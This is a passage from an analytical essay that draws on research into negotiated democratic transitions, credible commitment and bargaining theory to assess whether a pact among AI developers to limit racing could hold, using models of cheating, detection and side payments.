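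He measured the balance of power by each country's first multiparty parliamentary election, usually around 1990. If the Communists or their opponents won more than 60%, he classed that side as dominant, and otherwise he called the balance equal. He then looked at how free each country was in 2000. Where democrats had dominated, as in Poland, Hungary, Czechoslovakia and the Baltic states, stable democracy came quickly. Where the old rulers had dominated, as in Belarus and most of Central Asia, the result was an equally stable dictatorship. In both cases the stronger side wrote the rules to fit its own beliefs.

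The evenly balanced countries had the most trouble. Moldova came closest to a pact, and its democracy was still unsettled a decade later. In Russia, reformers and the Soviet government nearly reached an agreement in the summer of 1991, but hardliners attempted a coup before it could take effect. A second standoff ended in violence in 1993. Within a year of independence, Tajikistan fell into a civil war that killed fifty thousand people.

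McFaul argues that uncertainty about who is stronger can lead both sides to think they will win. He says earlier scholars missed this because they studied countries where a stalemate had ended in compromise and deliberately ignored the failures. In Angola, for example, the two sides had been deadlocked for decades without a pact.

McFaul's theory also has exceptions. Opponents of communism won decisively in Armenia, Georgia and Bosnia, but wars over borders held democracy back. Romania and Bulgaria did better than their beginnings suggested, which he attributes to the prospect of joining the European Union and NATO. Both explanations are plausible, but with only 28 countries, a theory that adds a new factor for each group of exceptions will fit the past well whether or not it is right.

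How often pacts succeed depends on which transitions are counted as pacts, and scholars disagree about Poland. Iakovlev counts it as a successful pact. The 1989 Round Table reserved 65% of the seats in the lower house for the Communists and their allies, and let the Communist leader, General Jaruzelski, become president. Solidarity then swept the seats open to competition. Poland never held another election with reserved seats, and the arrangement over the presidency soon broke down. McFaul therefore thinks the winners imposed democracy in Poland once the vote had revealed their strength. He takes the same view of Hungary, and sees no element of a pact in Czechoslovakia, which Iakovlev also counts as a success.

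Removing those three countries from Iakovlev's sample would lower the success rate only from 64% to 62%. The more important disagreement is about what the pact did. The two accounts of Poland can both be right if uncertainty led the rivals to negotiate and the lopsided election made the result stable. But in that case the agreement started the transition and did little to bind anyone afterwards, since within a couple of years the stronger side dropped the terms it disliked.

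### Longer comparisons

Studies of longer periods have found better results for negotiated transitions. Scholars have sorted the regime changes of the twentieth century into negotiated transitions, collapses, changes directed by the old elite and foreign interventions, and compared the democracies that resulted. Iakovlev cites several such studies in which negotiated transitions are the most likely to lead to democracy. But these studies have the same weakness as Iakovlev's own sample. Rulers who are willing to negotiate tend to come from regimes, such as party dictatorships, that are likely to give way to democracy anyway.

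The results also depend on how researchers define democracy. *Democratization During the Third Wave* (Haggard and Kaufman 2016), a review of the field, compared two of the most widely used datasets. Even when the dates were allowed to differ by two years, only 55% of the transitions in one dataset also appeared in the other. For this reason alone, a success rate from any single source should carry a wide margin of error.

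Haggard and Kaufman also doubt that elites deserve so much credit. They found that mass mobilisation contributed to about half of all transitions between 1980 and 2008, and that it had lasting effects on how democratic the country became. Their earlier article *Inequality and Regime Change* (2012) found conflict over the distribution of wealth in just over half of transitions between 1980 and 2000. Their review criticises theories based only on elite strategies for failing to identify what gives leaders a reason to keep their commitments. This fits the finding about unions, which could still strike after the agreement was signed.

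*Democracy by mistake* (Treisman, 2019) covers every democratisation between 1800 and 2015. Treisman summarised each of almost 300 episodes and judged how well different theories explained it. A compromise between deadlocked groups fitted only 14–20% of cases, depending on the definition of democracy. Mistakes by the rulers contributed in 66–85%. Some rulers called an election they expected to win, as General Pinochet did in Chile. Others started a war and lost it, or made small concessions and lost control of what followed. Treisman writes that even in Spain, the model of a pacted transition, regime insiders chose leaders they trusted to preserve the system, and those leaders then dismantled it.

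His judgements rest on hindsight, which can make a decision that turned out badly look like an error. He also studied only successful democratisations, so he can't say how often the same mistakes left a dictator in power. But his results are a reason not to assume that everyone who signs a pact understands what they are giving up. Poland's Communists, for example, thought they could win an election. A party that signs because it overestimates its strength has reason to regret the deal once it discovers its mistake.

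### Warning signs around elections

Most of this research explains outcomes after the fact. Dewal, Goldstone and Volpe (2013), in *Forecasting Stability or Retreat in Emerging Democratic Regimes*, asked whether elites' behaviour could show in advance that a new democracy was in trouble. They examined 43 elections in 40 low- and middle-income countries between 1991 and 2007. Fourteen coincided with a retreat from democracy, meaning a successful coup, an election cancelled or postponed indefinitely, or a ban on the opposition.

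Two coders went through news reports month by month, from eighteen months before each election to six months after it. They counted cooperative acts, such as bringing opponents into the government, and acts likely to cause conflict, such as arresting opponents. The countries that retreated averaged 5.1 cooperative acts and 7.7 acts likely to cause conflict. The stable countries averaged 3.4 and 3.1, so cooperative acts were about as common there as those likely to cause conflict.

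The countries heading for trouble had more cooperative acts than the stable ones, probably because leaders were trying to prevent it. In Thailand, Prime Minister Thaksin Shinawatra offered to step down if protesters left the streets. The offer was one of four cooperative acts in two years, compared with twelve hostile ones. The army overthrew him in 2006.

Dewal and colleagues then built a statistical model from the four kinds of event that best predicted the outcome. Violence by the opposition multiplied the odds of a retreat by about seven, and a struggle over the constitution by about three. Repression of the opposition raised the odds by 70%, while a decisive win in a fair election cut them by 94%. The model correctly classified 11 of the 14 retreats, which is the 79% reported in the article's abstract, and 26 of the 29 elections without a retreat.

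These results are less impressive than they look. The researchers tested the model on the same elections they had used to build it, and they estimated four effects from only 14 retreats. One predictor also overlaps with the outcome, since banning an opposition party counts as both repression and a retreat.

Retreats were also far more common in the sample than in real life, because the researchers deliberately included about one for every two other elections. Suppose a retreat follows one election in twenty. Among 200 elections, the model would correctly flag about eight of the ten retreats but also raise around 20 false alarms, so most of its warnings would be wrong.

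### Whether outsiders go to the hardest cases

International involvement was associated with worse results in this study. Outsiders pressured the rivals to reconcile, or intervened to promote a fair election, in nine of the 14 retreats. Pressure alone was present in six of the retreats (43%) and four of the 29 other elections (14%).

The simplest explanation is that foreign governments get involved when a country is already in trouble. In Congo-Brazzaville, militias loyal to a former president occupied a town in July 1996, and the violence grew into a civil war. In June 1997, President Chirac of France appealed to the leaders of the two sides to stop fighting. Ceasefires and peace talks followed, but the former president took power that October. Chirac's appeal failed, but it can hardly have caused a conflict that had started eleven months earlier.

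Haggard and Kaufman describe a similar problem with military interventions on behalf of democracy. Recent American interventions have been in poor or resource-dependent countries with undemocratic neighbours, and many others were attempts to end civil wars. Few of these countries would have had good prospects for democracy without intervention.

Dewal and colleagues discuss this explanation but do not think it is the only one. Foreign pressure may also encourage the opposition to demand more and take greater risks, because it is a sign that the government is losing support abroad. The study cannot show which explanation is right, because it does not compare equally troubled countries that did and did not attract outside attention. However, neither kind of outside involvement was among the four events that best predicted a retreat, which hints that foreign pressure was mostly a response to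 domestic trouble. The evidence better supports the study's more modest claim, that outside pressure cannot replace the rivals' own willingness to cooperate, and does not justify concluding that such pressure wrecks agreements.

### What the numbers mean for an AI agreement

The 64% success rate for political pacts is a poor starting estimate for an AI agreement, mainly because it applies to negotiations that have already begun. The signatories of the Accord have agreed to meet regularly but have not begun to negotiate limits on each other. A forecaster who gave serious negotiations a 30% chance of starting, and then applied the 64%, would estimate only a 19% chance of success. Even for political pacts, the sample of 45 is small enough that sampling error alone could put the underlying rate anywhere from about 50% to 77%.

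That calculation also assumes that the political pacts succeeded at something an AI agreement would need to do. Iakovlev measured success by whether a country became a democracy, and Poland did even though important terms of its pact did not last. If AI developers agreed to limit the speed of development and the strongest developer dropped the limit two years later, the agreement would have failed. The share of talks that did not collapse, 36 of 45, is a slightly better guide, because a broken guarantee of vital interests counted as a collapse. But that share still reflects only the early years of a pact, and seven of the 36 deals were kept without achieving their purpose.

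Democracy followed 94% of the talks with a union and 46% of those without, a difference that is more useful than the overall average. Unions could punish politicians for breaking a deal. Without an identifiable organisation that could do the same to AI developers, a forecast for an AI agreement should start closer to 46%, then be reduced for the chance that talks never begin.

McFaul's findings suggest that a close race between developers may not lead to a lasting agreement. Two developers of similar strength might compromise because neither is sure of winning, but they might also refuse because each expects its next model to put it ahead. If they do sign, a breakthrough at one company could, like Poland's election, show everyone which side is stronger and give that side a reason to abandon the terms. An agreement is more likely to survive if the parties decide in advance what happens when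 one of them pulls ahead.

Joint statements and summits would be a poor way to judge whether an agreement among AI developers was holding. Cooperative gestures were more common in the democracies that were about to fail than in those that survived, so a burst of them could mean the agreement is in trouble. The number of hostile acts distinguished the two groups of democracies much more clearly.

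## When keeping the agreement serves each party's own interest

A union that can still strike after the signing gives politicians an interest in keeping their word. The political scientist Barry Weingast used this point in *The Political Impediments to Economic Reform* to distinguish a promise from a credible commitment. A government is credibly committed to a reform only if it can carry out the reform and has an interest in doing so. Without that interest, it has only made a promise, which it can easily break.

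### Why losers accept defeat

In *Democracy and the Market* (1991), Przeworski asked why a party that loses an election accepts the result instead of calling on the army or its own supporters to overturn it. His answer assumes only self-interest. The losers comply if they expect to do better over the years under the rules, even counting the elections they will lose, than by trying to overthrow the rules.

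Suppose a term in office is worth 10 to a party and a term in opposition is worth 2. Subverting the system would bring an average of 5 per term, after allowing for the chance of failure. A party that expects to win half of all future elections would average 6 per term under the rules. It gives up 3 by accepting today's defeat and gains 1 in every later term, so it will comply if it is reasonably patient. If its chance of winning drops to a quarter, the average falls to 4, and it will not accept defeat however patient it is.

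Improving the party's chances of winning could rescue the deal, and so could making losing less painful. If a term in opposition were worth 4 instead of 2, even the party with a one-in-four chance of winning would average 5.5 and have a reason to comply. Weingast makes the same point in a later essay, quoted by Econlib: "all successful constitutions lower the stakes of politics".

An AI developer that is behind its rivals is in a similar position to the losing party. It might accept limits on its progress if it thought it could still catch up and would stay in business until then. If the limits would keep it behind for good, it would have a strong reason to break them.

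### Agreeing on what counts as a violation

Przeworski's argument explains why one party might comply, but not how the others manage to punish a party that doesn't. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats this as a coordination problem. In his model, a ruler can survive the opposition of one group of citizens but not of all groups at once. He can rob one group as long as the others stand by, perhaps because he shares the proceeds with them. The groups would all be safer if they resisted every such abuse together, but a group that resists alone fails and suffers for it. If they also disagree about what counts as an abuse, none can be confident that the others will join in.

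A pact can solve this problem by defining the violation in advance. Once all parties have signed the same list of limits, each knows what the others will regard as cheating, and knows that the others know this. Weingast's main historical case is England's revolution of 1688. The Stuart kings had been able to act against one political faction with the support of another, until James II alienated both. The settlement that followed set written limits on the crown, and a later king who crossed them could expect both factions to object.

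In the later essay, Weingast gives four conditions that a pact must meet to enforce itself:

- It must set rules and procedures that are clear enough to coordinate everyone's reactions.
- It must make all the parties better off.
- All the parties must move at the same time.
- Each party must be willing to punish violations.

The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a violation may benefit some of the parties who are supposed to punish it. Weingast argues that these parties will lose more in the long run if the pact collapses than they gain from the violation. His example is the United States in 1798, when the governing Federalists passed laws that let them jail opposition newspaper editors. Enough Federalist voters found this illegitimate that they helped vote out their own president, John Adams, in 1800.

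The Accord only partly meets these conditions. Its signatories have to move together, since they all face the same deadlines in December and January. But the rules are vague, and no signatory has promised to do anything if another breaks them. A violation by Google that harmed only Meta would test the fourth condition, because it would show whether OpenAI would object.

*Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) extends the argument to communities without a government to enforce their rules. People can still punish a wrongdoer by refusing to deal with him, but they need an institution to announce what is punishable. In their model, this works only if the institution's rules have qualities such as clarity, stability, openness and universality. When a rule is unclear, people can dispute what it covers, as they did over whether Google's experimental version of Gemini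 2.5 counted as a release.

Each party also has to learn when another party has been cheated. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) models a ruler who needs captains to win his battles and is tempted to keep their pay once he has won. If he deals with each captain separately, a captain he cheats will desert, but the rest won't know and will go on fighting for him. The captains can foresee this, which limits how many of them he can credibly promise to pay. If he gathers them in a court where they can talk, one captain's complaint may turn them all against him. Myerson shows that the ruler is better off with the court, even though it could bring him down, because it lets him recruit a larger army.

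AI developers' separate promises to governments resemble the deals made by a ruler without a court. The regular meetings planned under the Accord could become something like a court, but only if the companies use them to complain about each other as well as to discuss best practices.

### A model of two developers

A simple repeated game shows when restraint would serve each developer's own interest. Each month, two developers choose whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each earns 3. If both race, each earns 1, because they spend heavily and neither gets ahead. If one races while the other holds back, the racer earns 5. Each developer multiplies next month's earnings by a discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for a more patient company.

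Suppose each developer follows a harsh rule: show restraint until the other is caught racing, then race forever. Suppose also that cheating goes unseen for k periods. A developer that keeps the agreement earns 3 in every period, which is worth 3/(1 − d) in total. A cheat earns 5 for k periods and 1 from then on, which is worth (5 − 4d^k)/(1 − d). Keeping the agreement pays at least as well if

d^k ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

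The numerator is what the cheating party gains in each period before it is discovered, and the denominator is what it loses when the other side retaliates. The minimum value of d is 0.5 if the other side detects the cheating after one period, 0.79 if detection takes three periods, and 0.89 if it takes six.

These thresholds are easy to meet. A company that discounts future profits by 15% a year still values a dollar due in six months at about 93 cents. With these payoffs, it would keep the agreement even if its cheating would go undetected for almost five years. Impatience alone is therefore unlikely to ruin an agreement between AI developers.

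The result changes if cheating might win the race outright. Let q be the probability that by the time of discovery, the cheat has a permanent lead and will go on earning 5 per period whatever its rival does. Retaliation then works only with probability 1 − q, and the condition becomes

d^k ≥ 0.5/(1 − q).

| Periods before discovery | Minimum d if q = 0 | If q = 0.25 | If q = 0.4 | If q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
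| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 | Impossible |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.94 | Impossible |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.97 | Impossible |

An almost perfectly patient developer would still cheat if it had a 50% chance of escaping punishment forever (q = 0.5). The company with the 15% discount rate would keep an agreement with a six-month detection delay only if it estimated q at below about 46%. If it also saw a 50% chance each year that an outside event, such as a government takeover of the industry, would end the contest, that limit would fall to about 24%.

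The payoffs are invented, so these percentages are not estimates for any real company, but the same pattern would hold with other numbers. Quicker detection and heavier penalties, discussed in a later section, make restraint easier to sustain, while the chance of a permanent lead can make it impossible to sustain.

### What the model leaves out

The basic model's most important omission is that a race could end in a catastrophe for everyone. With d = 0.95, a three-period delay and q = 0.5, the model predicts cheating, because restraint is worth 60 and cheating is worth 65.7. If every period in which either developer races also carries a 1% chance of a disaster that wipes out all future earnings for both, restraint is still worth 60 but cheating is worth only 56.1, so the agreement holds. With a six-period delay and the same risk, cheating is worth 60.8 and the agreement narrowly fails.

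A small shared risk can make restraint rational even for a company that has a good chance of winning the race. This is probably the best theoretical reason for hope about an AI pact, but it only works if each company believes its own restraint will reduce the danger. A developer that expects its rivals to race anyway will face the danger whether or not it holds back. A developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals may even conclude that the world would be safer if it cheated and won. Fear of catastrophe can therefore help preserve an agreement that the parties already trust, but it does much less to create that trust.

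The danger of racing also makes threats of retaliation less credible. If a return to racing might kill everyone, the victim of cheating would rather forgive the cheat and restore the agreement. The cheat can predict this and exploit it. Nuclear powers have the same problem with threats of massive retaliation. A pact between AI developers therefore needs penalties that the victims would be willing to carry out.

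The model also omits the victim's losses. The condition above depends only on the cheat's payoffs, so it is the same whether the victim earns nothing for six months or goes bankrupt. But the difference matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to sign. Weingast's paper on economic reform suggests that such a company would weigh the gains from a successful deal against the losses from a failed one, each multiplied by its probability. A company that would gain 10 from a successful pact and lose 30 from a broken one should sign only if it thinks the chance of success is above 75%. Two companies could therefore both have good reasons to comply and still never reach an agreement, because neither was sure enough that the other would comply.

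A developer might also see a rival buy many chips and wrongly conclude that it was cheating. Under the harsh rule, that one mistake would end cooperation forever. A more forgiving rule would let cooperation survive the mistake, but it would also punish real cheating less. Adding more companies makes this worse, since any of the Accord's six signatories could cheat, and each would have to watch five others.

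### When power is about to shift

The developers in the model face the same payoffs every month. A side that expects to become much weaker may break an agreement that suits it today. James Fearon made this argument about war in his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, and Robert Powell developed it in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Both asked why states fight when fighting destroys things they could have divided peacefully. One answer is that a rising state can't commit not to use its future strength.

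Two hypothetical states are dividing territory worth 100 a year for three years. A war would settle the division for good but destroy a fifth of the remaining value. One state is declining, and its chance of winning a war will fall from 70% today to 30% from next year. Fighting now is worth 168 to it (70% of 240). To keep the peace, its rival can offer it the whole 100 this year. But over the following two years, the rival will concede only 48 in total, which is what the declining state could get by fighting then (30% of 160). Peace is therefore worth at most 148 to the declining state, so it attacks now.

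Both sides would gain if the rising state promised to be generous later, but nothing would make it keep that promise. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 60%, peace could be worth up to 196 and there would be no reason to fight. The bargain fails when the shift is both large and fast, because only a gradual shift gives the two sides time to adjust the terms.

Institutions can sometimes protect the declining side. Before the American Civil War, Congress kept the numbers of slave and free states equal, which gave the South a veto in the Senate even though the North's population was growing faster. The *American Civil War Project* describes this "balance rule" as a credible commitment that the national government would not harm slavery. The two sides had to extend the rule each time the country expanded. They did so in 1820 and 1850, but failed to reach another compromise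 in 1861, and the South seceded. The bargain was also appalling, because it kept the peace among free citizens by protecting the enslavement of millions of people who had no say in it.

Newer democracies have used similar devices. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast, in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, argue that a democratic bargain lasts when each group can punish the other for breaking it. Many successful transitions gave the old elite extra seats in parliament, a friendly upper chamber or some other veto, so it kept some power after losing its majority.

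How equal the parties should be at the start is less clear. McFaul found that countries where the rival sides were evenly balanced had the most trouble after communism. Corrales (2006), in *Power Asymmetries and the Origins of Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion using evidence from Venezuela, other Latin American countries and the early United States. He thinks constitutions last best when the incumbents are strong and the opposition is only slightly weaker, because incumbents have no reason to share power with an opposition that is too weak and are afraid to negotiate with one that is too strong.

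The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because McFaul asked which countries became democratic and Corrales asked which constitutions satisfied the opposition enough to last. A dominant group of democrats can impose a good constitution without making a pact. No AI developer can impose terms on the others, and if one could, its terms might not be good. Corrales is therefore probably the better guide, though his evidence comes from only a few cases.

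### Colombia and Sudan

Colombia and Sudan both tried to share power by taking turns. Colombia's arrangement lasted its full term, while Sudan's ended during the first turn.

The Colombian pact, known as the National Front, ended a conflict between Liberals and Conservatives that had killed around 200,000 people. From 1958 to 1974 the presidency alternated between the parties every four years. They also split the seats in Congress, the cabinet posts and most government jobs equally, whatever the election results. Most laws needed a two-thirds majority in Congress, so neither party could govern alone.

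In the model's terms, neither party had much to gain from cheating under the National Front. A party that gave up the presidency kept half the government and would get the presidency back in four years. Its rival couldn't secretly take more than its share, because anyone could count the ministers. Since the shares were fixed, a swing in public opinion towards one party did not change what the other was owed.

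The agreement to alternate the presidency held through its last turn, probably because the parties' relationship continued after alternation ended. They competed in an ordinary election in 1974, which the Liberals won, and went on sharing government jobs for several more years. Game theorists would have worried about that last turn because the Conservative president, Misael Pastrana, had no further alternation to look forward to in 1974 and so had less reason to leave. If the Liberals had expected him to stay, they would have had less reason to hand over power to him in 1970, and the whole arrangement could have unravelled. An AI pact with a fixed expiry date would need a similar continuing relationship among the developers after it expires.

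The National Front bound the two parties to each other, as they had designed it to do, but it was far from a complete success. It shut out everyone who belonged to neither party, and guerrilla movements emerged during its 16 years.

Sudan's generals and civilian leaders signed their agreement in August 2019, four months after the army had removed the dictator Omar al-Bashir during mass protests. An 11-member council would lead the country for 39 months until elections. The military would choose five members, the civilians would choose five, and the two sides would choose one together. A general would chair the council for the first 21 months and a civilian for the remaining 18. A peace deal with rebel groups in 2020 reset the timetable. On 25 October 2021, weeks before civilians expected to take over the chair, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan dissolved the council and arrested the prime minister.

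This was alternation in form only, because the generals would hand over the chair once and never get it back. They also had more to fear from losing it than a Colombian president did. Security forces had killed more than 100 protesters in Khartoum in June 2019, and an inquiry was under way. The civilian government also wanted control of the army's many businesses. Like Fearon's declining state, the generals were approaching a time when they would be weaker, but they still commanded the troops. The civilians could reply with strikes and demonstrations, and foreign donors could suspend aid, but none of this was enough to reverse the coup.

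Colombia and Sudan differed in many other ways. The leaders of the two Colombian parties came from the same social class and had governed together before, and neither party had an army comparable to Burhan's. Comparing one pair of countries can't show that the terms of the agreements caused the different outcomes. But the timing of the coup fits the theory well, because the generals broke the deal when they were about to lose something by keeping it.

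### How quickly power shifts between AI developers

Colombia's parties could wait four years for their turn because half of the government would still be worth about the same by then. What AI developers compete for changes much faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half of the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. In November 2026 it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its tests, which mostly involve software.

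At that rate, a developer that secretly kept working through a three-month pause would have a model that could handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as its rival's could. After six months the ratio would be 3.2, and after a year, ten. If developers took turns at the frontier, a turn as long as a Colombian presidential term would cover 13 doublings. Taking turns would therefore be a poor way to share the frontier, because the company that went first might never have to give up its turn.

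These ratios measure the size of a lead, not how long it would last. The evidence so far suggests that leads in AI are usually short-lived. The best developers have repeatedly overtaken one another, and rivals learn a lot from each other's products, publications and former employees. If that continues, q is low, and in the model a pact with reasonable detection could hold.

The best reason to think q is rising is that AI now does part of the research that produces better AI. Anthropic estimated that its Claude models, under human supervision, led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI reported that when its agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed an estimated 46% in October, up from 23% in March.

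Partial automation gives less of an advantage than one might expect from these numbers. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. OpenAI's agents were also uneven, with a success rate of 79% at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. But the gain grows quickly as the human share shrinks, and at 90% automation the same calculation gives a tenfold speed-up. A company that went from 26% to 90% during a secret six-month run might well be impossible to catch, unless it ran short of computing power or had to wait for slow experiments.

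The chance of a permanent lead is therefore probably lower today than it will be in a year or two, which is a reason to make a pact early. Waiting would also make it clearer which company is ahead, and that company would then have less reason to sign. However, each company in the model decides based on its own estimate of q. Executives who expect AI to take over its own improvement soon worry most about the race, but they also have the strongest reason to think that a few months of cheating would win it.

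Powell's argument suggests that a pact could run for a few months at a time, so that the parties can adjust it before a shift in power becomes too large. It could also limit how fast each developer progresses and give a company that fell behind some protection or compensation, which the next section discusses.

### Company promises that depend on rivals

Several developers' safety policies already include clauses that take rivals' behaviour into account. These clauses look like the conditional strategies in the repeated game, in which each player shows restraint as long as the other does. Whether they would work that way depends on what they commit the company to do.

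Anthropic's policy has changed the most. Its original 2023 promise to pause made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent. A revision in October 2024, kept in the 2025 versions, made the exception much wider. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

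In the February 2026 version, which replaced the promise to pause, Anthropic says it will delay development if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. This clause has more conditions than Anthropic's exception did. OpenAI must confirm that the rival has done this, announce the change publicly, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so these conditions may not last.

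In its February 2025 revision, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework presented some of its protections as recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that they would do little good if only one company adopted them. Google DeepMind's own adoption might depend on whether other developers did the same. A further revision in September 2025 covered more kinds of risk, including models that might resist human control.

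There is a reasonable case for all of these clauses. If a rival has already released a model that helps people build biological weapons, keeping a similar model off the market protects almost nobody. A promise to stop whatever happens could put the least careful developer in the lead. And a company that admits it will respond to its rivals is being more honest than one that makes an absolute promise and abandons it under pressure.

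Most of these clauses, however, are a weak form of reciprocity. Retaliation works in the repeated game because the cheat loses 4 in every period. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards after a careless release by xAI, the harm would fall mostly on the public. xAI might face a slightly stronger competitor, but it could also benefit, because its own release would no longer look unusual. A developer that wanted weaker standards across the industry could even bring them about by triggering its rivals' clauses.

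The company that wants to relax its rules also decides whether a rival's conduct justifies doing so. OpenAI's requirement to announce the change gives outsiders a chance to object. Anthropic's 2026 promise is harder to check. When several companies are close together, each can sincerely believe that it isn't in the lead, and if they all made Anthropic's promise, none would have to delay.

The clauses therefore mainly let a company stop being careful under certain conditions, and they give its rivals little reason to be careful themselves. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safety efforts is a partial exception, because a rival that improved its safeguards could expect Anthropic to follow. But this benefits a rival only if it wants higher standards and was holding back for fear of being the only company to adopt them.

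Developers could make these exits reciprocal with only modest changes to the wording. A developer could promise to delay a type of training run for as long as named rivals did the same, and let an outside evaluator decide whether they had. It could also promise to give notice before resuming, so that no rival fell months behind without knowing it, and to stop again once the rival returned to compliance. The harder problems are that antitrust law may block such promises and that someone has to be able to see what the rivals are doing.

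## Side payments and guarantees for those who give something up

A developer that would fall behind under a pact has little reason to sign unless somebody makes up for its loss. Negotiators in democratic transitions had the same problem with generals, business owners and trade unions. They offered four kinds of inducement: compensation for what a party gave up, immunity from punishment for past acts, a reserved share of power (seats, offices or a veto) regardless of how people voted, and a share of future revenue. A union can spend compensation immediately, but an amnesty has value only as long as later governments respect it.

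### Spain: compensation for lower wages

When Spain's parties met at the Moncloa Palace in 1977, prices were rising by about 25% a year and wages by 30%. The government wanted workers to accept smaller pay rises, within a band based on expected inflation. In return, according to Encarnación, it offered 30% more money for unemployment benefits and extra spending on education, housing and job training. A new wealth tax and an end to secret bank accounts would help pay for this. The independent unions would also receive the assets of Franco's state-run union.

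Many union leaders disliked the idea of a pact, and one had warned that it would weaken the working class. They went along with it because the Socialist and Communist parties, which they trusted, had agreed to it. The government then put the accords to parliament, which approved them almost unanimously. Further deals followed until 1986, so a government that cheated the unions would soon have had to negotiate with them again. By 1982 inflation had fallen to about 14%. Social spending rose from 9.2% of national income in 1975 to 13.9% in 1986, which suggests that workers got much of what the parties had promised them.

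These concessions hurt the governing party, the Union of the Democratic Centre. Employers complained that a centre-right government was carrying out a socialist programme, and they deserted the party. Its share of seats fell from 47% in 1977 to 3% in 1982, and it never recovered.

Spain's generals got a much worse deal. In September 1976 Prime Minister Adolfo Suárez assured them that he would not legalise the Communist Party. They had only his word, and seven months later he legalised the party because he had decided that democracy would be more credible if the Communists took part.

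### Uruguay: immunity for the armed forces

In August 1984 the heads of Uruguay's army, navy and air force reached an unsigned understanding with three political parties at a naval club in Montevideo. The military allowed an election that November but barred several leading politicians from running, including Wilson Ferreira, whose National Party had refused to negotiate on those terms.

What the parties promised in return is still unclear. According to Human Rights Watch, people believed the armed forces would keep considerable power under the new government and avoid prosecution for human rights violations. Gregorio Álvarez, the last military president, said in a complaint to the UN Human Rights Committee that the pact provided for two later amnesty laws. The first, in 1985, covered political offences. The second, in December 1986, stopped the state from punishing soldiers and police for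 the dictatorship's crimes. Álvarez had an interest in this version, because a Uruguayan court had convicted him in 2009.

The immunity lasted much longer than the commitment problem would suggest, probably because Uruguay's army had left office with its unity intact. The Supreme Court upheld the 1986 law and voters endorsed it in a referendum, as the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights noted. A second attempt at repeal failed narrowly in 2009. By then prosecutors were using loopholes in the law. Parliament cancelled it in 2011, after the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled against it. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down key parts of the cancellation, so many cases stalled again.

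A quarter of a century of protection was probably long enough for most of the officers, but it harmed people who had no part in the negotiations. The poet Juan Gelman, whose pregnant daughter-in-law disappeared in Uruguay in 1976, tried for years without success to get the country's courts to take up her case.

### Venezuela: a share of power and of the oil

When three parties signed the Pact of Punto Fijo in 1958, Democratic Action was so much larger than the other two that they feared permanent exclusion. The three therefore agreed that each would get ministries, state jobs and contracts no matter who won the election. Terry Karl points out in *Petroleum and Political Pacts* that Democratic Action deliberately used less power than its votes would have given it. Its rivals could survive and hope to win later, which gave them a reason to defend the system. One of them, the Christian Democratic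 party COPEI, went on to win the presidency.

A second document, which all the presidential candidates signed, extended the guarantees to other groups. Industrialists got subsidies, tariffs on competing imports and a promise that the state would not seize their property. The army got better equipment and pay, and an implicit promise that nobody would call it to account for its role under the dictator. Unions got a new labour code, and the state spent more on food and housing for the poor. Even before the signing, business leaders had begun to act as if they had a stake in democracy. When a rebellious air force general offered the presidency to the industrialist Eugenio Mendoza in July 1958, Mendoza, who had been negotiating with the parties since the previous year, turned it down.

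Oil revenue paid for nearly all of this. Companies paid the lowest taxes on the continent and unions bargained for the highest wages, so neither side had to give up much for the other. Karl warned in the early 1980s that the pacts rested on the assumption that oil money would never run out.

*Revisiting the Issue of Democratic Deterioration in Venezuela, 1974–1998* (Gauna, 2017) describes what happened when it did. The economy shrank every year from 1978 to 1985. Foreign debt rose from $2 billion in 1973 to more than $35 billion in 1982, and by the middle of the decade almost 70% of export earnings went on servicing it. Higher bus fares set off riots in 1989, and by some estimates more than 400 people died in the two days that followed. Hugo Chávez led a failed coup in 1992 and won the presidency in 1998 by running against the parties that had shared power for forty years.

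Gauna doesn't think oil is a sufficient explanation. Much of the debt dates from the boom years, when presidents controlled the state's oil wealth with few checks on how they spent it. The party system also made it hard to punish corruption or bring in new leaders. Still, the pact had a basic financial weakness, because each group came to expect its subsidies or jobs every year, while the income that paid for them rose and fell with the oil price. Shares set as a percentage of revenue would at least have shrunk automatically, though that may not satisfy people who have lost half their income.

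### A price at which both developers would sign

An example shows how a side payment could make an AI pact workable. Two labs are racing for a prize worth 100. There is a 20% chance that the race ends in a disaster that destroys the prize. If it doesn't, the leader has a 60% chance of winning and the laggard has a 40% chance. Racing is therefore worth 48 to the leader (80% of 60) and 32 to the laggard (80% of 40). The remaining 20 is the expected loss from the disaster.

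A safe pact would save that 20. But suppose it also freezes the leader's advantage, so that the leader has an 80% chance of the prize and the laggard only 20%. The leader gains 32 by signing and the laggard loses 12, so the laggard refuses, even though the two labs together would be better off.

The laggard does at least as well as it would by racing if the leader pays it 12 or more, and the leader does at least as well as it would by racing if it pays no more than 32. A payment of 22 splits the gain equally, leaving the leader with 58 and the laggard with 42.

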